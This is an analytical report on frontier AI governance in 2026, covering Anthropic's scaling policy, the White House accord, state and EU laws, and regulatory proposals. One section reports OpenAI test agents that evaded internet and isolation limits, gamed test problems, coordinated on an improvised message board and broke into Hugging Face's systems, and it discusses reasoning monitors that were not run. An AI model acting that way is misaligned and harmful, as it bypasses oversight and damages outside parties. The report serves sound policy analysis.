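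That reading is defensible, since the company wants to detect AI progress that accelerates itself. But it also means that AI could take over much of the research without triggering the strongest commitments, as long as other obstacles grew at the same time. The company decides the meaning of a threshold that it would have to act on, and it settled on this reading while its models were getting closer to that threshold.

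### A separate document for the law

Anthropic was acquiring legal duties while it loosened its voluntary promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic meets these duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic explains that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures, and that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not as any statute defines it.

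There are practical reasons for this separation. Laws in different places define risks differently, and a policy that tried to satisfy all of them would be long and hard to follow. But the separation also means that if Anthropic missed a goal on its roadmap, or departed from one of its commitments about competitors, it would not necessarily be breaking the law unless it had made the same promise in the compliance document. Readers have to compare the two documents to see which commitments the law requires the company to keep.

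Williams and Freund note that the information in the Risk Reports looks broadly similar to what is expected in California's quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and under the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic can rewrite its policy again, but it would still owe regulators much of that information.

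## September to December 2026: the White House accord

In July 2026, the same week Anthropic issued version 3.4 of its policy, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. On 29 September, six companies signed a new set of voluntary safety promises at the White House.

### What happened at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could hack, using fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models were supposed to have no internet access and mostly to work alone. They got around both restrictions, went online to look for answers to their test problems, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI names cheating as a main cause. Some of the problems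 may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed.

OpenAI had monitors that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. Staff also missed earlier signs. In late May, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. After an outage in early July, the security team fixed some of the flaws and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage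 did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

The New York Times published a harsher account on the day of the signing, which The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). It reports that two employees had warned top executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the newspaper's summary, reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), they were told that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years,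 sources say* (2026) cites five people who say that staff raised security concerns before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The two accounts differ in much the same way as the two explanations of the Challenger accident. OpenAI says the people in charge did not understand the warning signs, while the newspaper says they received a warning but put the release schedule first. Both accounts could be true, since the emails were about monitoring in general and the missed signs were about particular agents.

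OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and responded with measures that no law required. It paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It also told staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is evidence that a developer will slow down voluntarily, at what OpenAI describes as significant cost. But the company did so only after its models had attacked outsiders, and while the industry was watching.

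OpenAI also invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The groups wrote 91 pages about that week, which included the attack but not the signs that staff had missed in May and June or the alarm of 27 June.

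### The pressure for an agreement

By September, politicians had several reasons to act. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on the 22nd found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had done too little to prevent major harm, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Midterm elections were six weeks away. Several heads of AI companies, most vocally Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had themselves called for slower development.

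Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal for a legal "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The companies therefore faced some threat of regulation, but not an overwhelming one, because President Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress had reached an impasse. Under the economists' models, an industry in this position will promise something, but less than a law would require.

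### The four layers

The accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is one page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its main provisions. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, with attention to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats;
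2. an internal team with the power to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator, to assess whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

The first layer includes a promise that models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as OpenAI's models had just done. The second might have helped in July if the team had noticed that OpenAI's monitors did not cover its hacking tests. The fourth is perhaps the most useful, because it lets people who find a problem bypass executives who are worried about a release date. The employees who emailed OpenAI's executives would have had a better chance of being heard by directors who had to read such reports, provided the committee was willing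 to overrule management.

The third layer has a flaw in its wording. The auditor is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Responsible Care's auditors had much the same task, and researchers found no significant effect on pollution or accidents.

### Who signed, and what "morally binding" means

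Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The president also signed. Reports from September call Musk's company xAI, but The News International called it SpaceX, another company he heads, on 3 October, as did reports from December. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign. Neither did any foreign developer, although several had joined the Seoul agreement of 2024.

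Trump called the accord "morally binding", and his other remarks suggest he meant that the companies had given their word and he trusted them to keep it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he praised their "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard to send anyone in to examine them. He expected agencies such as the FBI to catch anyone who used a model for harm. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes a description of the accord as "almost like a constitution", though the accord, unlike a constitution, has no courts to enforce it.

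### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead it. Its first action followed an incident at Anthropic. A model the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

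The task force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that they adopted a charter on 15 October. Stan (2026) explains in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this gave them until mid-February to decide how the government should handle the technology. One of them is building a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, and two officials are running a working group on the accord. But the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so it is hard to say what the leaders would do about a late report.

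The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do | What the deadline leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
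| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish, against what standard, and whether the public will see the results |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far ahead the timeline may run |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet |

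The dates are an improvement, because on 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor. A similar deadline seems to have helped after Seoul. But there is no deadline for acting on what the auditor finds, which is much harder than hiring one.

The order of the dates is also odd, because companies have to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for their controls. An auditor that starts on time may have nothing to audit against, unless it brings its own standard or helps the company write one. If it helps write the standard, it would later be judging its own work.

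Reports differ on how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord itself "nonbinding". "Nonbinding" is the more accurate description as long as missing a deadline has no stated consequence.

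In the same week, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft made another set of promises. They endorsed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for safe and human-centered AI, after talks convened by King Charles III.

### Four questions for the accord

The companies and the White House agreed on the four layers, but each company writes its own controls and minimum standards. The accord mainly adds checking, since three of its four layers exist to make sure that the first one works. However, the checkers are all the company's own staff, its directors or an auditor it hires. Nothing in the four layers or the deadlines prevents a company from lowering its standards later.

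The News International found no stated consequences in the accord for a company that ignores it. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceptive claims, so a company that falsely announced it had met a deadline might face a case, but one that openly missed the deadline would not have deceived anyone. On this evidence, the accord is a voluntary commitment like those of 2023, despite the president's signature.

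Its contents are quite different, though:

| Promise to the White House in 2023 | Is it among the four layers of 2026? |
|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangers | Partly: companies monitor their models, and an outsider assesses the controls |
| Share information about risks with one another and with governments | No, though the task force is building a separate reporting system |
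| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | No |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | No |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | No |
| Publish what each model can do, with the results of safety tests | No: reports go to a committee of the board |
| Study risks to society | No |
| Help with problems such as cancer and climate change | No |

The accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments but goes further into how a company runs itself. Companies now promise to give an internal team power over safety controls, involve their directors, and accept an outside assessment of those controls. In 2023, they agreed only to outside testing of their models. The accord also applies while a company is still training a model, which matters because OpenAI's agents first learned to get around their restrictions during training, in a model the company never meant to release.

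The missing items are not necessarily a retreat. Five of the six signatories also made promises in 2023, which they intended to last until regulation covered the same issues, and no federal law has done so. But the loss of emphasis on publication is a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 promises because companies had published evidence, however patchy. If the auditors' reports go only to directors, outsiders will be able to count auditors and committee meetings but will learn little about whether the models are under control.

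### Evaluators already inside two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had given outside evaluators access before the task force set its dates. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

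OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within a scope it agreed with OpenAI. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms go well beyond what the accord requires. An evaluator with the right to publish can warn the public even if the directors do nothing, and one with the same access as an employee is harder for the company to steer away from awkward subjects. Anthropic and OpenAI may already have met the December deadline for hiring an auditor. If so, the deadline matters mainly for the other four signatories.

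Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because the government sends bank examiners and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported more pollution once the plants could no longer choose them. METR may be better at resisting pressure to please the company, since its influence depends on a reputation for candor, but other companies are free to pick someone more accommodating. OpenAI's terms are also weaker in one respect, because an agreed scope can leave out the most revealing events, as it did in August.

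Because METR works inside both companies, one group of people can compare the safeguards of two rivals, which neither company could do alone. If its methods have a blind spot, though, both companies will share it.

### The case for the accord and the case against

The administration's best argument for the accord is that it came together quickly. Six rivals agreed on a common structure within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure and had set dates for it two months later. Congress had produced nothing comparable. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, which supports the view that detailed rules can become outdated before they pass. Zuckerberg presented the accord as "a start", and its text leaves room for later legislation.

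Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". If so, the accord might ease the assurance problem, because a company has less to fear from spending more on controls when its main competitors do the same. But the accord does not cover other companies, and each of the six can decide how much to spend on controls. None of them promised to delay a model, which is the step that leaves a company most exposed to its rivals.

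The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the accord for its approach. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees a path toward a self-regulation standard for frontier AI and calls the framework a positive step in many ways, but accepts that it leaves other questions unanswered. Reaching such a standard depends on the companies agreeing on a common one, and the deadlines call for internal standards, so there could be six different ones.

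David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing laws would punish companies that neglected security. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. It is also unclear how well they apply even then. Duball reports that Anthropic, in its stock market prospectus, cited uncertainty about which laws might cover harm done by chatbots. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident may settle part of the question, but only for damage a company can afford to pay for.

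Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the accord's approach. Pascal told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the harm, because developers make unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences. The accord addresses none of the three directly. But Pascal's claim is too strong, because Anthropic's filters and OpenAI's pause were voluntary and each probably reduced some risk.

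Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the White House meeting showed a government listening to people's concerns without giving up its belief that regulation holds back innovation. The danger is that a voluntary promise can relieve the political pressure that produced it, as the oil industry's voluntary standard did after 1991. By December, the pressure for AI regulation had not clearly eased. Democrats were about to take control of Congress, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had all published proposals for federal rules.

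Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, suggested the most practical amendment. He welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. The companies could keep almost everything else in the accord, including their own controls and choice of auditor, and someone with no stake in the release date would read the findings.

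## 2025 and 2026: laws and proposals that would replace promises with duties

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risks from AI, but three states and the European Union had. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although SB 315's main duties start a year later. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. A code of practice sets out how these makers can comply.

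California's lawmakers built on the companies' own frameworks. In the act's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), they found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The governor signed the act two years and ten days after Anthropic published its first policy. In this case, defenders of voluntary commitments were right to predict that good promises would become law before a disaster forced lawmakers to act.

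The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat much of California's wording.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Same | Same | Makers of general-purpose models, with safety duties for the most capable, normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
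| Who writes the safety standard | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, within duties set by the Act and the code |
| Who verifies it | No routine outside check | No routine outside check, though a state office reviews incident reports | An auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
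| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A developer that meets the computing test but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties. It must report serious incidents, publish basic facts about each model and not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. A startup that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing could therefore train one of the world's most powerful models without a safety framework.

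### A company's own rules, with a penalty attached

New York and Illinois have copied California's requirement that a large developer publish its own safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards for each threshold, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. A developer that violates its framework can be fined.

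California's law would have changed some of the disputes of 2025. It requires a large developer to publish its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, so Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably be a breach today. Google might argue that the experimental release was mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts. xAI could face a lawsuit for releasing a model that failed the company's own honesty test, although it could point to the exception in its framework for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks.

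The laws still let each company choose its own level of safety. If xAI wanted to raise its limit from 50 percent to 75, it could do so without any official's approval, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic gave its reasons when it dropped its pause commitment, so the law would have required nothing more even if the commitment had been in the separate document the company uses for legal compliance. A duty to explain does discourage changes that a company would be embarrassed to defend, but the company can still make them.

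California also excuses a false statement about risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. New York and Illinois have the same exception. It is fair, since nobody should be penalized for an honest mistake about a poorly understood technology, but it means this part of the law does little about people who sincerely underestimate their own risks.

The definition of a serious incident has gaps too. In all three states, the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that lost its best model to a foreign spy agency might not have to report it until someone was hurt. The intrusion at Hugging Face might not have counted either, because it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially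 higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The EU's code is broader and treats a serious breach of a model's security as reportable even if it harms nobody.

### Why lawmakers let companies write the rules

Defenders of this approach usually make Ball's point that detailed technical rules soon go out of date. Thomas notes that a framework designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. The laws' own thresholds illustrate the problem. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, which is ten times California's threshold and a hundred times the EU's. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, but it cannot adopt them.

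This is a good reason to keep test scores out of statutes, but a weaker reason to leave them to the company, because a regulator with the right staff could also revise a rule in weeks. New York has taken a small step toward giving a regulator that role. Its new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements, but it has no express power to set a minimum level of safety.

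The offshore drilling rule of 2010 similarly made oil companies follow management systems that they wrote themselves. But the government also had separate technical rules for wells and a permit system, while the American AI laws have neither. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to operate without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the state's costs. This requirement is weaker than a licence, since the statement covers names, addresses and owners, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

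### Outside checks in Illinois and Europe

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes Illinois's compulsory audit from the laws of California and New York, under which a developer only has to describe its policy on outside assessment. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a broader shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

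From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied. The report must describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

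These terms are better than those of the White House accord, which contains no promises to the public. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Even with a ban on paying for a good result, a company can hire a different auditor the next year. The audit also shares a flaw with the accord, because a company could get a clean report by faithfully following a lax framework.

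In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and have the Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw it. That makes the AI Act the only one of the four laws with a clear power to take a dangerous model off the market. The Act also has a considerable advantage over a purely voluntary scheme, because its duties apply even to companies that choose not to sign the code. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and remained bound by the Act.

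Neither California's law nor the EU's appears to have produced a fine so far. The Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In California, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI denied the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell how often developers have reported incidents, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, will start publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027.

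### A fine against a week's delay

Suppose a developer can release a model a week earlier by skipping a test that its framework requires. California could fine it at most $1 million. The smallest company with the full duties has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $9.6 million a week, so the maximum fine equals about 17 hours of its revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would take in about $960 million a week, and the fine would equal just over ten minutes of its revenue.

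This exaggerates the temptation, since a company keeps selling its existing models while it waits. If a week's delay costs only a tenth of a week's revenue, the smaller company loses $960,000, slightly less than the fine. The larger one loses $96 million, 96 times the fine, so breaking the rule would be cheaper than keeping it even if punishment were certain.

The EU's maximum fine for the larger company would be $1.5 billion, more than 15 times the cost of the delay. A company facing that fine would wait unless it thought the chance of punishment was below about 6 percent. An American fine could still do some good if it led to bad publicity and lawsuits, but the fine itself is too small to influence the companies whose models are likely to be the most dangerous.

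The state laws may do more by protecting employees. In California, a developer cannot punish staff whose job is to manage serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can fix it. A large developer must also provide an anonymous channel for these reports, update the employee who made the report every month and share the reports with its directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring its hacking tests would have a protected route to the board, although the directors would not have to act on the warning.

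### Amodei's plan for federal law

Some of the strongest criticism of these laws has come from a company they cover. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei called transparency laws insufficient. He wanted developers to face rigorous testing, as makers of cars, aircraft and drugs do, and the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular risk reports to what California and New York require, and make each frontier developer engage at least one independent evaluator. The full framework, published the same month (Anthropic, 2026), also asks governments to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

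On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to control the pace of the frontier as a whole. The plan would let the government block risky training. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

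The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance. After training a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait before using it to help create the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

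The difference suggests how much a company thinks it can do alone. Amodei thinks a wait of at least 60 days is reasonable if all frontier developers have to observe it, but Anthropic will accept less than a quarter of that while its competitors are free to carry on. There may be other reasons to start with a shorter wait, such as learning how it works in practice. Even so, if the argument about rivalry is right, we should expect this difference from a sincere firm.

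Anthropic went further in one respect. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, which suggests that investors were not alarmed. The delay counts against the strongest version of the case against voluntary restraint, but no rule required it and Anthropic alone chose its length.

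Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. The proposed legal waits would add 360 to 540 days, enough time for a legislature to react, though perhaps not to pass a law.

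Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the federal rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, agrees on both points but thinks that even Anthropic's best practices fall well short of what is needed.

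If Congress passed the plan, it would address most of the objections to voluntary promises, because competitors in the United States would face the same rules, outsiders would judge the models, and the government could act before an accident. It would not bind developers abroad, for whom Amodei proposes international coordination and export controls. It would also need a regulator able to tell which training runs are risky, and no American agency yet has a record of doing that.

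### Self-regulation under supervision

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulator. Thomas has worked out in some detail how such a body could function.

Congress would require every developer above a certain size to join a self-regulatory organization, and would create an agency to supervise it. The Frontier Model Forum could fill that role, since every major American developer except xAI already belongs to it. Members would fund the organization, so it could offer market wages. The organization would write the rules, inspect companies and impose fines, suspensions or, in extreme cases, a ban on operating. The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can hand to a private body.

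Small changes, such as an updated test for biological risk, could take effect at once, though in finance the government has 60 days to reverse such a change. Larger changes would go through public comment and take months. If a model scored above a set level on a biological test, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. The organization could suspend a model released without those tests, and the agency might have its own power to sue if the organization failed to act.

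FINRA's record is mixed. Thomas acknowledges a 1994 price-fixing scandal among brokers and Bernie Madoff's fraud, both of which led to reforms. He argues that a supervisor could watch a dozen AI developers more closely than FINRA can watch its 3,000 firms. But a small membership also has risks. If each of 12 developers had a seat on the board, as he suggests, the board would need at least 13 independent directors to outvote them, and would have to find that many experts who neither worked for the industry nor hoped to.

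This scheme improves on INPO by making membership compulsory, and on the oil industry's standards by giving a public agency control over the rules. It deals well with rivalry and firms that never sign. It does less to make companies pay for the harm they cause, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, whether in fines or damages. Hassabis's proposal would have the same strengths only if membership were compulsory and the government could enforce the standards. Otherwise it would be closer to today's Frontier Model Forum.

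### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which the government would choose the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government could then draw on technical skill that it could not hire directly.

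Because a company picks its own regulator, a private regulator could gain business by being lenient, as auditors in Gujarat did, unless the government caught it and took away its licence. Thomas points out that the government would need its own tests to check the regulators' work, so it would repeat much of that work. Good results would also prove little about a regulator when disasters are rare.

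Two weaker versions make participation optional, so a careless developer could stay out. Under Ball's proposal, all the companies in a certified body would lose their protection from lawsuits if one member's failure caused the body to lose its certificate. This would give members a reason to watch one another, as nuclear utilities do, although Thomas notes that this pressure would be weak in a body with few members. California's SB 813, a pending bill, would license private organizations to verify AI companies and offer the companies similar benefits.

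| Weakness of voluntary promises | State laws | Amodei's plan | Supervised self-regulator | Licensed private regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders bear most of the harm | Small fines | Lawsuits remain, up to what the firm owns | Fines and suspensions | Loss of approval |
| Rivals gain from one firm's restraint | Each firm still sets its own level | Common rules for US firms | Common rules for members | Only if regulators are equally strict |
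| The firm judges itself | Outside audit in Illinois only | Outside tests and embedded evaluators | Inspectors employed by the industry's body | Regulator that the firm chooses |
| The firm can rewrite its promise | Yes, if it explains why | No | Not alone | No, but it can change regulator |
| Some firms never sign | Covers large developers in the state | Covers US frontier developers | Compulsory membership | Compulsory, except in the weaker versions |
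| Safeguards must work beforehand | No power to stop a release | Power to block training and release | Tests before release | Approval before release |

### Who benefits from a strict law

Sacks has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they should control. He argues that expensive rules would protect rich developers from smaller competitors. In an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he attacked an "Anthropic-written safety bill" circulating in Congress. The bill would have covered models above 10²⁵ operations, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

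He may well be right about that number, because computing gets cheaper and a threshold that covers only the largest companies today could cover startups in a few years. But Sacks also wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". The state laws already nearly meet this condition, since they reserve their main duties for companies that earn over $500 million. Thomas adds that the computing power for a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that this expense, rather than the cost of compliance, keeps small firms out.

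People who want regulation also worry about regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal for federal law described preemption, which would stop states from passing their own rules, in far more detail than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. A company would benefit from preemption even if the tests were never introduced.

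Amodei's plan is harder to explain this way, since he opposes broad preemption and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. It could still favor Anthropic, which already has evaluators and would find the rules easier to meet than some competitors would. Lawmakers can address this by judging each provision separately, whoever drafted it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, so they have not led to regulatory capture yet.

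Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline developers. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". Liability has advantages, because it needs no specialist agency and applies to harms that no regulator foresaw. The EU will make more use of it when strict product liability rules start on 9 December. But liability is weakest against accidents too large for a company to pay for, and Amodei and Mowshowitz both think it is not enough alone.

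A more practical objection is that governments may lack the skill to regulate AI. Thomas cites rigid hiring rules and low salaries. California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency agencies, which usually respond to disasters. New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should help pay for specialists, but money alone may not attract people whom AI companies also want to hire. A weak regulator can be worse than none if its approval reassures the public without good reason.

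### Private standards and the antitrust suit

If the state cannot regulate well, private standards may be the best available option, though good regulation would be better. They can also prepare the way for a law. All three states require developers to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices", so a better private standard could raise the level of every framework at once, while a worse one could lower it, as the oil industry's standards did.

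Amodei describes how good practices spread without a law. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Amodei has an obvious reason to believe this, and Mowshowitz warns that candidates may cite a practice only to please Anthropic. But embedded evaluators spread in much this way in 2026, from Anthropic's promise in September to OpenAI's agreements in November. A long pause is unlikely to spread this way, because a company that copied one could still fall behind.

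Companies could try to solve that problem by agreeing to slow down together, but American competition law makes this legally risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

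Publicly supporting a policy is very different from making a secret deal, and the suit may fail. Even if it does, it could do harm by making lawyers nervous. Two sincere companies that would both prefer to pause need to assure each other that they will, and those messages could become evidence against them.

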